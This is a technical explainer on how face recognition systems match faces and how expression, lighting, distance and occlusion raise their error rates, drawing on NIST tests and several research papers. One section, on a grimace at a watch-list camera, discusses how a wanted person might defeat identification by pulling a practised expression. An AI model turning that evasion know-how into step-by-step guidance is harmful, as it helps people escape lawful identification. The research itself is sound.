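# Face recognition errors under changes of expression, lighting and occlusion, and what they mean for identification and targeting

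## How a face recognition system decides that two faces match

Face recognition software compares images of faces and measures how similar they are. People use it to unlock their phones, border agencies use it to check travellers against their passports, and police forces use it to try to identify people recorded by security cameras. Armed forces use it too. Early systems relied on features that engineers specified by hand, such as the distances between points on the face. From about 2014 developers switched to deep neural networks, which are programs trained on example photographs, and errors fell steeply. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) repeated an older test that searches for people among the police mugshots of 1.6 million others. The best algorithm of 2018 missed about a twentieth as many people as the best of 2013. The US National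 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the test, and vendors, buyers and critics of the technology all quote its results.

The software can fail to recognise the right person, or it can identify the wrong one. The first error can leave a traveller stuck at a passport gate, and the second can lead police to arrest a man for a stranger's crime. The two errors have partly different causes, and a setting that makes one rarer makes the other more common, so a single figure for "accuracy" is not very informative.

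### From photograph to score

Suppose a camera above a station entrance photographs a woman entering. Her picture is the probe image, the new image that the system has to check or identify. The system compares it with a gallery, the operator's stored set of known faces.

The first step is face detection, in which software scans the whole frame and draws a box around each face without identifying it. The detector may box a face on a poster, or the wrong person where several stand close together. It can also miss a face that is in deep shadow, turned away or half hidden by a scarf, and then no later step runs. NIST counts cases where software produces nothing usable from an image as failures to enrol, and *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2020) tabulates them separately from matching errors. At a passport gate the failure is obvious and the traveller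 tries again, but on a street camera it may never be noticed.

In the alignment step, the software finds landmarks on the boxed face (eyes, nose, mouth, jaw), then rotates and scales the picture until the eyes sit in standard positions. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) cites a test of FaceNet, a Google system, in which alignment raised accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63%, cutting errors by about two thirds. If the software misplaces a landmark, for example because a hand covers the mouth, the next step receives a skewed face.

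A neural network then turns the aligned face into a template, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. Each developer uses its own template format, so two agencies with different software can exchange photographs but not templates. Grother and colleagues saw no prospect of a standard format in 2018. The weakness of this step is that the network produces a template from almost any crop, even a badly blurred one. Some systems therefore check image quality first and ask for another picture if it is poor, which works when the person is standing still and wants to be let through.

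The comparison step takes two templates and produces a similarity score. A common score is the cosine of the angle between them, which treats each list of numbers as an arrow in a space of several hundred dimensions. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and around 0 if they are unrelated. Other developers use other scales. The score is not the probability that the two pictures show the same person.

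A score can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores that the same algorithm gives to other pairs. Patrick Grother, who has led much of NIST's testing, demonstrated this in a June 2026 talk, *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), using two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart and the scores from four algorithms. An algorithm from 2014 gave the pair 0.562, which was a failure because about one pair of strangers in 500 would score as high. One from 2025 gave a lower score, 0.4118, but this was a strong match because fewer than one pair of strangers in two million would reach it. Another recent algorithm gave 6803.72, which was also a strong match.

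### What training does to the template

Face matching works only if two pictures of the same person produce templates that lie close together, even if she is smiling in one and tired in the other. Kilany and Mahfouz describe the field's central aim as reducing the variation among one person's templates while increasing the differences between people. Developers pursue this aim through the loss function, the formula that scores the network's mistakes during training.

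Developers train the network on labelled photographs of many thousands of people. For each person, the training program keeps a reference direction, roughly the middle of where that person's templates should fall. The program passes a batch of photographs through the network, measures the angle between each resulting template and every reference direction, and calculates a penalty from these angles. It then adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to lower the penalty and repeats the process with the next batch.

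An ordinary loss gives a small penalty as soon as the template lies clearly nearer to the right person than to anyone else. A margin-based loss asks for more. It adds a fixed angle m, the margin, to the angle between the template and the right person before making the comparison. In the widely used version called ArcFace, the penalty for one photograph of person y is

L = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ_{j≠y} e^(s·cos θ_j) ) ]

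where θ_j is the angle to person j's reference direction and s is a constant that sets how sharply the penalty rises. Say a template lies 40 degrees from its owner's direction and 60 degrees from the nearest other person's. The cosines are 0.77 and 0.50, so the photograph is already on the right side. With a margin of half a radian, about 29 degrees, the first angle counts as 69 degrees and its cosine drops to 0.36. Now the wrong person is ahead and the penalty is large. Training goes on pulling the template inwards until it is nearer to its owner by the whole margin. Repeated over millions of photographs, this packs each person's pictures into a tight cluster with empty space around it.

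Almost none of the people a face recognition system will be used on appear in its training set. The network can group a stranger's photographs together only to the extent that what it learned from other faces carries over, and what it learned depends on the training photographs. The total penalty in training is a sum over all of those photographs, so the common kinds affect it most. If one photograph in ten thousand shows someone shouting, training can reach a low total while still placing shouting faces badly, because very few examples moved a shouting template towards the calm one of the same person. When the system later compares a stranger's shouting face with a calm photograph of her, it gives a low score even though the two show the same person.

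Grother and colleagues recount that much of the early research with neural networks aimed at tolerance of pose, lighting and expression, and used press and social media pictures with many images of each of perhaps ten thousand people. Developers also add variety themselves, for instance by generating several head poses from one photograph. These efforts explain why an ordinary smile causes far less difficulty for modern software than it did for the software of 2010, but only measurement can show how well the software handles a particular rare condition.

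### The threshold and the two errors

In the last step, the system compares the score with a threshold, T. It declares a match if the score is at or above T, and no match if the score is below it. Grother describes T as something the system's owner sets to implement a policy. No property of faces fixes its value, and the owner's choice determines two error rates.

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between images of different people that the system wrongly declares a match. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it wrongly rejects.

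FMR(T) = different-person comparisons scoring T or more ÷ all different-person comparisons

FNMR(T) = same-person comparisons scoring below T ÷ all same-person comparisons

In an invented example, ten pairs of photographs of the same person score 0.91, 0.88, 0.85, 0.83, 0.79, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.41. Ten pairs of photographs of different people score 0.62, 0.53, 0.44, 0.38, 0.33, 0.29, 0.24, 0.19, 0.12 and 0.07.

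| Threshold | Strangers wrongly matched (FMR) | Same person wrongly rejected (FNMR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 3 in 10 | 0 in 10 |
| 0.50 | 2 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.60 | 1 in 10 | 2 in 10 |
| 0.75 | 0 in 10 | 5 in 10 |

No threshold classifies every pair correctly, because one same-person pair (0.41) scores lower than three pairs of strangers. An owner who can't tolerate a false match has to use a higher threshold, further down the table, and will miss more people. Better software widens the gap between same-person scores and stranger scores, which is the only way to reduce both kinds of error at once.

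If a poorer camera lowers every same-person score by 0.12 and the threshold stays at 0.60, the FNMR doubles from 2 in 10 to 4 in 10. Poorer images can also change the scores between strangers. The example also shows why "no match" is weak evidence that two pictures show different people. Grother and colleagues warn that face recognition algorithms are not built to rule anyone out, since a low score can come from a different face or a bad photograph.

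Real systems work at far lower false match rates than one in ten. Grother quotes Apple's figure for Face ID on its phones, which is about one in a million, and higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. To set a threshold for such a low rate, a tester has to run the algorithm on a great many pairs of photographs of different people and find the score that only the required share of pairs reach. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, did this for four commercial algorithms, using passport-style photographs of 2,091 people, at rates from one in a thousand down to one in a million. That many people make a little over two million pairs, so the strictest threshold depends on only the two or three most similar pairs. An agency that calibrates on a small collection of its own photographs has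 the same problem, or a worse one.

The false match rate (FMR) also depends on which people are compared. NIST advises estimating it from pairs of people similar in age, sex and ethnicity, since random pairs are too easy to tell apart. Even then, one threshold gives different rates for different groups. In Grother's chart of men aged 20 to 35, an algorithm with a nominal FMR of about one in 33,000 has a rate of roughly one in 24,000 when both men come from Poland and one in 1,550 when both come from Ghana. A quoted FMR is an average over some population, which may differ from the population the system is used on.

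### One comparison, or a search through many

Verification compares one face with one stored face to check a claimed identity, as at a passport gate. The two rates above fully describe its accuracy, except for failures to find a face. Identification compares one face with a whole gallery of stored faces to find out whose it is, and operators run it in two different ways.

A watch list is a small gallery of wanted people. The system compares passers-by on camera with this gallery, but almost none of them are in it, and staff can't look into thousands of results a day. The operator therefore sets a threshold, and the system raises an alert only for a score above it. Grother and colleagues group this with a licensing office checking whether new applicants are already on file under another name, because in both cases the default assumption is that the person isn't in the gallery.

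A detective with a single picture from a crime scene has time to look at many faces, so the system returns a candidate list of the highest-scoring gallery faces in order, often without applying a threshold. In Grother's illustration, a search returns eight candidates with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. A threshold of 3.0 would leave only the first, but without a threshold the search returns eight faces whoever is in the picture. If the culprit has never been in the gallery, every candidate is wrong, so Grother gives the algorithm a false alarm rate of 100% in such a search. Avoiding a misidentification then depends on the person who reviews the list.

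Two more rates measure errors in searches. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return a match. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return that person. N denotes the number of people in the gallery, and R the number of candidates the reviewer looks at.

FPIR(N, T) = searches for absent people that return anyone scoring T or more ÷ all searches for absent people

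FNIR(N, R, T) = searches for enrolled people whose own entry is not in the top R with a score of T or more ÷ all searches for enrolled people

N appears in both because each extra face in the gallery is another chance for a lookalike. As Edakoth and colleagues point out, identification needs a higher threshold than verification to keep the risk of a false positive the same.

NIST's 2018 report shows how many more matches a system misses when it applies a strict threshold. One Microsoft algorithm searched mugshots against a gallery of 12 million people and failed to rank the right person first in 0.45% of searches. When NIST set the threshold so that only one in a thousand searches for people who weren't in the gallery returned anyone, the same algorithm missed the right person in 15.8% of searches of that gallery. Most of those people were still ranked first, but their scores fell below the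 threshold. The algorithms of 2018 are long out of date, but the gap shows why it is worth asking whether a vendor's figure was measured with a threshold.

### How good the software is on cooperative subjects

NIST's verification test is the usual source for current figures. NIST sets a false match rate (FMR), finds the threshold that produces it for each algorithm, and ranks the algorithms by their false non-match rate (FNMR) at that threshold. Neurotechnology, a vendor that competes in the test, restates NIST's table as of 19 October 2026 on its page *FRTE 1:1 Verification*. The table lists one algorithm for each of 451 developers.

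| Photographs compared | FMR | Lowest FNMR | Median FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot with mugshot | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo with border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, head angles 45° or more apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Border photo with border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
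| Border photo with kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

Everyone in these sets is cooperating with being photographed, but the quality of the images differs. The visa photographs and mugshots are posed, frontal and of high quality. Officers take the border photographs with webcams, often in a hurry, and some faces come out dark against a bright background or partly outside the frame. The faces are also small, with the eyes 38 pixels apart on average, compared with 113 in the mugshots. Kiosks take pictures without an operator, and many of these are taken from above the face.

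The choice of algorithm hardly matters on mugshots, where the median developer misses about twice as many people as the best, but both miss very few. On border photographs, the median misses about 17 times as many as the best. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the newcomer Iris ID, which falls between the two, ranked 112th on border photographs in the March 2026 edition, with an FNMR of 1.08% at an FMR of one in a million. The claim that face recognition now fails a few times in a thousand is therefore true of the leading algorithms on decent images, but it may be far from true of the one an agency bought, particularly if the purchase was years ago. On kiosk photographs, even the best algorithm rejects one genuine pair in 30.

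None of the six pairings isolates expression, and none uses people who are unaware of the camera or trying to defeat it. The 2023 edition did include a set of press-style pictures with turned and partly hidden faces. The lowest false non-match rate on that set was 2.93%, at a false match rate of one in 100,000. NIST has separate tests for searches, twins and faces in video.

A test on stored images also leaves out the camera, which may cause most of the errors. In 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security had 575 volunteers walk in small groups through four camera systems, and paired the cameras with ten matching algorithms. The median combination of camera and algorithm identified 93% of people, and the worst about 60%. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, the department attributed about 97% of the errors to the camera stage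 and 3% to the algorithm. The trials took place in a test building, and the Center found no independent body that publishes results from systems in everyday use.

Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the range of conditions within which face recognition is expected to work. Its limits cover pose (a head tilt within 8 degrees and a turn within 5), lighting, expression, blur, resolution and covered or closed eyes. The leading algorithms can now match many photographs taken outside these limits. Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for himself with photographs from other years, mostly later ones. Algorithms from about 2023 ranked him first, with a high score, from pictures in sunglasses, in shadow and with his head turned 60 degrees, and by 2026 algorithms could match him from a full profile. This test used only one man's face, in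 pictures he selected for a talk. The software still failed on a few of his photographs, and a search with one of them did not return him among the first 50 candidates.

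## What a change of expression does to a match score

NIST's main tests do not isolate expression, so they can't show how much a smile or a shout lowers a match score. To measure that, researchers photograph the same people in one room, under fixed lights, and ask them to change only their expression.

### How an expression moves a template

Opening the mouth wide lowers the chin, stretches the cheeks, and replaces the line of the lips with a dark gap edged with teeth. Scrunching the nose, as people do in disgust, raises the upper lip, narrows the eyes, and folds the skin beside the nose. Closing the eyes covers the irises with skin but doesn't change the outline of the face.

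The network receives only the pixels of the aligned crop, which don't indicate that the shape of her jaw is permanent and her open mouth is temporary. Unless the network has been trained to separate the two, the shout changes some of the numbers in the template much as a different face would. Alignment may add to the change, because a program that positions the crop partly by the corners of the mouth will scale a shouting face slightly differently from a calm one.

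In *Quo vadis Face Recognition?*, Gross, Shi and Cohn (2001) found that changes of expression mostly did not defeat the software of their day, contrary to their expectations. They tested two academic methods, Eigenfaces and Fisherfaces, and FaceIt, a leading commercial product. The gallery held one neutral photograph of each person, and the probe images came from the same recording session. In a collection of 116 people, FaceIt identified 96% of the smiling faces, 92% of the angry ones and 76% of the screaming ones. Eigenfaces identified 87%, 86% and 39%. Gross and colleagues suggested that most expressions deform mainly the lower face and leave enough of the upper face unchanged for a match, whereas a scream distorts both.

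When the search pictures were taken two weeks after the gallery photographs, FaceIt's recognition rate fell by about 18% across most conditions, nearly as much as it fell for screaming faces. Tests of expression usually hold everything else constant, but a system in use will face several changes at once.

### Seven expressions, three networks

Peña, Morales and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Expressions as a Vulnerability in Face Recognition*, repeated the exercise with neural networks. They used CFEE, a laboratory collection of photographs of 230 people under uniform light, in a controlled pose and with nothing covering the face. It has one photograph of each person with each expression. The researchers used seven expressions: neutral, happy, sad, angry, surprised, disgusted and fearful.

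They ran the photographs through three networks. VGG16 and ResNet-50 were trained on the VGGFace2 collection. The third and strongest, LResNet100E-IR, was trained with the ArcFace loss on a version of the larger MS-Celeb-1M collection. The score in this experiment is the straight-line distance between two templates, so, unlike with a similarity score, a lower number means the faces are more alike.

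The team then set up a search. They took one photograph of a person as the probe image and measured its distance to her other six photographs and to about 31,000 photographs of other people, roughly half of them laboratory pictures and half pictures of celebrities. A search for, say, her surprised photograph succeeded if that photograph lay closer to the probe image than any stranger's did. The share of searches that succeed in this way is the rank-1 rate. These are the average same-person distances and the rank-1 rates with a neutral probe image:

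| Expression to be found | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | LResNet100E-IR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.77, 96.0% | 0.50, 100% | 0.55, 100% |
| Sad | 0.73, 90.3% | 0.52, 100% | 0.53, 100% |
| Surprised | 0.73, 89.4% | 0.50, 100% | 0.51, 99.7% |
| Fearful | 0.78, 84.2% | 0.55, 98.8% | 0.56, 100% |
| Angry | 0.86, 77.3% | 0.61, 97.1% | 0.59, 100% |
| Disgusted | 0.96, 50.3% | 0.67, 94.4% | 0.65, 99.3% |

Disgust reduces performance the most on every network. VGG16 fails to find half of the disgusted faces, while the strongest network misses fewer than one in a hundred.

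The older networks did worse when neither photograph was neutral. When the probe image showed disgust and the stored photograph showed surprise, VGG16 matched the person in only 35.8% of searches and ResNet-50 in 77.8%. With an angry probe image and a surprised stored photograph, VGG16 succeeded in 44.4%. LResNet100E-IR succeeded in at least 99.2% of searches for each of the 42 combinations of probe and stored expression.

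Its average distance between images of the same person did rise, though, from 0.51 for neutral and surprised faces to 0.70 for surprised and disgusted ones, an increase of 37%. If the templates have length one, as is common, the angle between them widened from about 30 degrees to about 41. The searches still succeeded because the nearest stranger's template was usually further away than that.

Average distance alone does not determine how many people a system misses. On average, VGG16 placed happy faces slightly further from neutral ones than it placed sad faces (0.77 against 0.73), yet it found more of the happy faces. Peña and colleagues noticed that the distances for happy faces cluster tightly around their average, which means few smiles moved a person's template far enough to cause a miss.

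CFEE has only one neutral photograph of each person, so nobody could measure how far apart two neutral photographs of the same person would be. Some of that 0.51 is presumably the ordinary difference between any two photographs of the same person, but how much is unknown. The comparisons between expressions are therefore more reliable than any estimate of an expression's total effect.

### Expression and strangers' scores

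For each expression, Peña and colleagues also compared every person's neutral photograph with the photographs of the 229 other people, for a total of 52,670 comparisons. Expression hardly changed the distribution of these distances, although it did shift the distances between photographs of the same person. On the two stronger networks, the curves for different people were practically identical across expressions.

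A change of a given size in a face template matters much more when the two templates being compared start close together. Suppose, in an invented example, that two templates of one woman are 0.4 apart and a grimace moves one of them by 0.4 at right angles to the line between them. By Pythagoras, the distance grows to √(0.4² + 0.4²), or 0.57, an increase of about 41%. If a stranger's template is 1.3 away and the move is also at right angles to that line, the distance grows to √(1.3² + 0.4²), or 1.36, an increase of about 5%.

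With a fixed threshold, an unusual expression raises the false non-match rate (FNMR) and leaves the false match rate (FMR) about the same. Peña and colleagues conclude that people can't impersonate someone else just by pulling a face, but can easily hide their own identity that way. Their data support the first conclusion well, but support the second much better for VGG16 than for the strongest network, at least in their search.

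One reason for caution about the strangers' scores is the small number of comparisons. A border agency may work at an FMR of one in a million, and 52,670 comparisons can't show whether expression changes a rate that low.

The other comes from the search results. VGG16 gave a fearful and a surprised photograph of the same person an average distance of 0.73. With the fearful photograph as the probe image, the search found the surprised one 88.0% of the time, but with the surprised photograph as the probe image, it found the fearful one only 66.0% of the time. The distance between the two photographs is the same in both searches, so the difference has to come from the strangers, some of whom lay closer to the surprised probe image.

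A likely reason is that the search set also contained other people's surprised faces, and VGG16 grouped faces partly by expression. The comparisons of strangers would not have revealed this, because one of the two faces was always neutral. ResNet-50 has a smaller imbalance of the same kind (98.4% against 90.5%), and on LResNet100E-IR it nearly disappears (99.6% against 100%). Two strangers with the same expression may therefore get a somewhat higher match score from a weak network, but there is little sign of this effect with a strong one.

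When a search with no threshold misses the right person, it still puts a stranger at the top of the candidate list, even if that stranger's score has not changed.

### What the training photographs contain

Peña and colleagues ran Affectiva, a commercial expression-recognition program, on six widely used face datasets to find out why networks handle some expressions better than others.

| Collection | Photographs | Neutral | Happy | Sad | Disgusted | Fearful |
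|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M | 8.5 million | 83.7% | 5.7% | 0.2% | 4.6% | about 0% |
| MegaFace | 4.7 million | 82.0% | 4.5% | 0.1% | 5.0% | about 0% |
| VGGFace2 | 3.3 million | 64.5% | 28.2% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| CelebA | 203,000 | 62.2% | 33.3% | 0.1% | 0.9% | about 0% |
| IJB-C | 21,000 | 66.2% | 26.9% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| LFW | 13,000 | 61.2% | 28.0% | 0.3% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

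About 90% of the photographs are neutral or happy. Most come from the web, where people post pictures of celebrities looking composed or pleased. In VGGFace2, 0.1% of the faces are fearful, or about 3,300 out of 3.3 million. The last two collections are used mainly for testing, so a developer can report near-perfect accuracy on LFW without having tested the software on a frightened face.

Peña and colleagues suspect that this imbalance causes the uneven results. That fits how training works, but rarity can't be the whole explanation. MS-Celeb-1M has over 20 times as many disgusted faces as sad ones, yet the network trained on a version of it placed sad faces closer to neutral (0.53) than disgusted ones (0.65). Fearful faces, which were almost absent from its training data, came out at 0.56. How far an expression deforms the face seems to matter at least as much as how often it appears in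 the training data. The expression labels come from software, which may confuse one rare expression with another.

A direct test of the idea would be to train the same network twice, once on ordinary photographs and once on a set with balanced expressions. Peña and colleagues did not run this experiment, but they call for more balanced collections and suggest generating the missing expressions artificially.

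### Why passport photographs have to be neutral

An agency that issues passports controls only one of the two photographs in a later comparison. It can specify the applicant's expression in the passport photo, but not her expression at the gate years later. The best photo to store is therefore one whose template is close to the templates of all her other expressions.

The international passport specification, ICAO 9303, refers to a technical standard, ISO/IEC 39794-5, which requires a neutral expression (Grimmer, Veldhuis and Busch, 2024, *Efficient Expression Neutrality Estimation with Application to Face Recognition Utility Prediction*). The requirement is based on the assumption that a neutral face is the best source of information about identity.

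Peña's distances can be used to check that assumption. On LResNet100E-IR, the average distance from each expression to the other six is 0.57 for neutral, 0.59 for sad, 0.60 for fearful, 0.61 for surprised, 0.62 for angry, 0.64 for happy and 0.66 for disgusted. Neutral also has the lowest average on the other two networks. By this measure, a smiling photograph is nearly as poor a reference as a disgusted one, even though smiles are common in the training data, because a smile is close to a neutral face but far from most of the other expressions. However, the average gives every expression equal weight, and few travellers look disgusted at a passport gate, so the penalty for a smiling passport photograph would be smaller in practice than these figures suggest.

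To enforce the rule automatically, an agency needs a number for how neutral a face is. A draft of another standard, ISO/IEC 29794-5, treats expression neutrality as one component of image quality, on a scale from 0 to 100. NeutrEx, a measure from 2023, produces such a number in several steps. Software fits a three-dimensional model of a head, made of 5,023 points, to the photograph. The model keeps head shape, pose and expression as separate settings, so the software can reset shape and pose to standard values and leave only the expression. It then adds up how far the points lie from those of an average neutral face. If V is the fitted face, V_A the neutral average and D the total distance between them, then

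NeutrEx(V) = 100 × [ 1 − (D − D_min) / (D_max − D_min) ]

where D_min and D_max are the smallest and largest distances in a set of training photographs. A face at the smallest distance scores 100, one at the largest scores 0, and the software cuts off anything beyond those limits. Screaming and surprised faces lie furthest from neutral, mostly because of the points around the mouth and chin.

A useful score of this kind should identify the photographs that a matcher will fail on. The developers tested NeutrEx with two matchers, the open-source MagFace and Cognitec's commercial FaceVACS 9.6. They discarded the lowest-scoring photographs and measured the misses among the rest. In a collection with fixed lighting and frontal poses, discarding the worst 10% reduced MagFace's FNMR to about 4%. Matching that result with a rival score, from a program trained only to sort faces into neutral and non-neutral,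 required discarding 30%.

NeutrEx is slow, so Grimmer and colleagues built lighter alternatives from existing expression-recognition networks, training three kinds of classifier to separate neutral from non-neutral faces. Random forests and AdaBoost were clearly the most accurate at this, but the support vector machine reduced MagFace's misses more when the researchers used its scores to choose which photographs to discard.

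The results differed because the support vector machine discarded surprised and disgusted faces first, while the other two classifiers began with happy ones. A happy face isn't neutral, but MagFace can still match it, so discarding happy faces leaves a higher proportion of difficult ones. A strict test of neutrality therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a photograph will match. The breakdown by expression uses 341 photographs of 52 people, so the ranking of the classifiers could change with a larger set.

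Surprise was one of the expressions that lowered match scores least in Peña's table, but one of the most troublesome here. The way the photographs were paired may explain the difference. Every comparison in Peña's table includes a neutral face, whereas the 341 photographs that Grimmer and colleagues broke down by expression included none. A surprised face in that set would be compared with angry and disgusted ones, and surprised against disgusted was the worst pairing that Peña and colleagues found on their strongest network.

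### Grimacing at a watch list camera

If an expression can cause a miss, a wanted person might make it on purpose. *CrazyFaces* (Damer, Wainakh and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a story about a wanted man who wants to take a train from a station with a new face identification system. He remembers the police photographing him against a white background, so he knows what kind of picture the system holds. A friend builds him a recognition program from open-source parts, and he practises with it until he thinks he has found a grimace that it won't match to his face. The paper's subtitle calls this "unassisted" circumvention because he uses no mask, makeup or glasses. Grimmer and colleagues cite the work alongside Peña's as evidence that extreme expressions make a false non-match more likely.

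LResNet100E-IR found the right person in at least 99.2% of searches whatever the expression, but those searches had no threshold. The right photograph only had to be closer than anyone else's, whereas a watch list system also requires the score to clear a strict threshold. In NIST's 2018 test, such a threshold multiplied a Microsoft algorithm's misses even on ordinary mugshots. A grimace that increases the distance by a third might still leave the right person closer than any stranger, but it could easily make the match fail the threshold. Peña and colleagues did not report how many same-person pairs would fail at a fixed FMR, which a watch list operator would need to know.

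In a comparison using ResNet-50 on a set of example pictures, pulling a face changed the match score about as much as, or more than, wearing items such as glasses, a hat or a scarf. The comparison was an illustration and gave no error rates.

The plan also has practical weaknesses. The man practises on one program, but the station may run another that responds differently to the same grimace. He has to hold the expression whenever a camera has a clear view of him, because a single frame of his relaxed face may trigger an alert. Crossing the concourse with his face screwed up may also attract the attention of staff who would otherwise have ignored him.

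### Edited expressions and commercial services

Photographing hundreds of people with many expressions is expensive, so some researchers edit existing photographs instead. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built *OODFace*, a large benchmark, this way. It applies 30 kinds of change to three public collections, each at five strengths. Twenty are faults in the image, such as noise, blur and obstructions, and ten are changes in the person's appearance. Four of those ten change the expression by opening or closing the mouth or the eyes. The team tested 19 openly available models and three commercial services.

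Kang and colleagues' main collection is LFW, with 6,000 pairs of photographs. They measure accuracy, the share of pairs that a model correctly labels as the same person or as different people. The 19 models scored between 98.2% and 99.8% on the unedited pairs, and between 94.1% and 96.7% with edited expressions, averaged over the five strengths. Kang and colleagues describe the effect of the appearance changes as mild.

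A loss of about three points would still be substantial for models that make almost no mistakes on this test, if expression had caused it. The detailed results make that doubtful. These are the accuracies at the mildest and strongest settings for AdaFace, the best of the 19, and FaceNet, one of the oldest:

| Edit | AdaFace, mildest | AdaFace, strongest | FaceNet, mildest | FaceNet, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
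| None | 99.83% | 99.83% | 99.23% | 99.23% |
| Mouth closed | 96.86% | 96.49% | 96.12% | 95.07% |
| Mouth opened | 96.82% | 96.44% | 96.05% | 94.95% |
| Eyes closed | 96.79% | 96.34% | 96.05% | 93.58% |
| Eyes opened | 96.82% | 96.59% | 96.09% | 94.88% |
| Face made younger | 96.82% | 95.74% | 96.12% | 93.41% |
| Head turned left | 96.82% | 96.74% | 96.22% | 95.62% |
| Makeup added | 99.67% | 99.78% | 98.30% | 98.40% |

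AdaFace loses three points at the mildest setting whether the software opens the mouth, closes it, makes the face younger or turns the head. Some of that loss may come from the editing itself, because Peña counts 61% of the faces in LFW as neutral, and slightly closing a mouth that is already closed should not cause any loss.

The editing method offers a simpler explanation. This kind of software has to rebuild the whole photograph with an image generator before it can adjust the mouth or the eyes. If the rebuilt face is not quite the same person, it can cause matching errors even before the expression is changed. A three-point drop on LFW is about 180 pairs, and the other leading models also drop to between 96.6% and 96.8%, which is roughly what would happen if the same pairs had become impossible for all of them to judge correctly.

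The results for the other edits support the same conclusion. Kang and colleagues used different programs to add makeup and glasses, and at the mildest setting those edits lowered AdaFace's accuracy by less than 0.2 of a percentage point. They also warped photographs directly, without rebuilding them, to imitate the distortion from a quick facial movement. The mildest warping lowered accuracy by only 0.3 of a point, and accuracy fell steadily to 91.02% at the strongest setting. Under the expression edits, accuracy did not start to fall so gradually. On a second collection, of frontal and profile photographs, the mildest version of each of the four expression edits lowered AdaFace's accuracy from 95.45% to about 94.3%, so opposite edits again had about the same effect.

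To defend the realism of their edits, Kang and colleagues tested four models on faces edited to change their apparent age and on real photographs of people at different ages. The accuracies were similar, but the researchers made no such comparison for expression. Similar accuracy on two different sets of photographs also doesn't show that the errors have the same cause. Running the photographs through the generator without editing them, then measuring the accuracy, would show whether the generator itself causes errors.

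Until someone does that, the more informative number is the accuracy lost between the mildest and the strongest edit. For AdaFace, it is between 0.2 and 0.5 of a point for the four expression edits. For FaceNet, it is about one point for the mouth edits and 2.5 points for closed eyes. This broadly agrees with Peña's results, in that the effect is small on a strong model and larger on an old one. But accuracy counts both misses and false matches, so we can't confirm from this benchmark that the extra mistakes are misses.

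The three commercial services, from Aliyun, Tencent and iFLYTEK, show the same initial drop. Aliyun fell from 99.65% to between 96.55% and 96.71% across the four expression edits, and Tencent from 99.75% to between 96.47% and 96.72%. All three services found a face in every one of these edited pictures, although they often failed to when the researchers added noise or covered part of the face. For Aliyun and Tencent, closed eyes and open eyes gave almost the same result. iFLYTEK, the weakest of the three on unedited photographs, scored 93.23% with closed eyes and 94.10% with open ones. This gap of nearly a point between opposite edits is harder to attribute to the generator, and it suggests that closed eyes did make recognition harder for that service.

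## Lighting, distance and covered faces

A grimace leaves the whole face visible, but at night, in fog or from far away, the camera misses some of it. A scarf or dark glasses can hide more. Each problem's effect on the match score depends on what it removes or changes.

### What each fault does to the picture

Networks rely partly on small differences in brightness across the skin, such as the shading beside the nose. A camera records brightness in whole steps, commonly from 0 to 255. If one patch of skin reflects a tenth more light than the next, the two might be recorded as 150 and 165 in a well-lit picture. With a tenth of the light, they would be recorded as 15 and 16 or 17, and random sensor noise of two or three steps can hide the difference. Brightening the picture afterwards amplifies the noise along with the difference. Over-exposure also destroys detail, because every patch that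 is too bright is recorded as 255.

Fog lowers the contrast of a face image by adding scattered light, which turns the dark parts grey. Software can restore much of that contrast, unless noise or compression has already damaged the image.

Blur averages each pixel with its neighbours. Fine features such as the edge of an eyelid disappear first, while the broad layout of eyes, nose and mouth remains visible.

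Distance also reduces detail, because fewer pixels cover the face. People's eyes are about six centimetres apart. In a picture 4,000 pixels wide that covers ten metres of street, that is 24 pixels, and at twice the distance it is 12. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) quotes forensic guidance that systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes. Software enlarges a small face to the size the network expects, but this adds no detail.

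A camera on a tall pole or a drone captures more hair and forehead, and the brow and nose hide some of what lies below them. Alignment can't recover these hidden parts. At a downward angle of 50 degrees, the distance from eyes to mouth also appears to be about 64% of its true length (the cosine of 50 degrees), while the distance between the eyes appears unchanged.

When cloth, glass or a hand covers part of a face, its pixels replace that part of the face in the image. These pixels change the template, as an open mouth does, unless the network was trained to discount them.

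### Open models on damaged photographs

Twenty of the edits that Kang and colleagues made for OODFace imitate faults of this kind. As Zhang (2023), in *A Study on the Impact of Face Image Quality on Face Recognition*, points out, half of the pairs in the LFW test show the same person and half show different people, so guessing scores 50%. These are the LFW accuracies, averaged over the five strengths, for AdaFace, the strongest open model, and SphereFace, the weakest:

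| Fault | AdaFace | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.83% | 98.20% |
| Changed brightness | 99.73% | 95.68% |
| Changed contrast | 99.10% | 84.01% |
| Snow | 98.83% | 87.23% |
| Fog | 91.02% | 86.10% |
| Motion blur | 94.09% | 87.67% |
| Out of focus | 87.34% | 79.71% |
| Gaussian noise | 87.68% | 73.13% |
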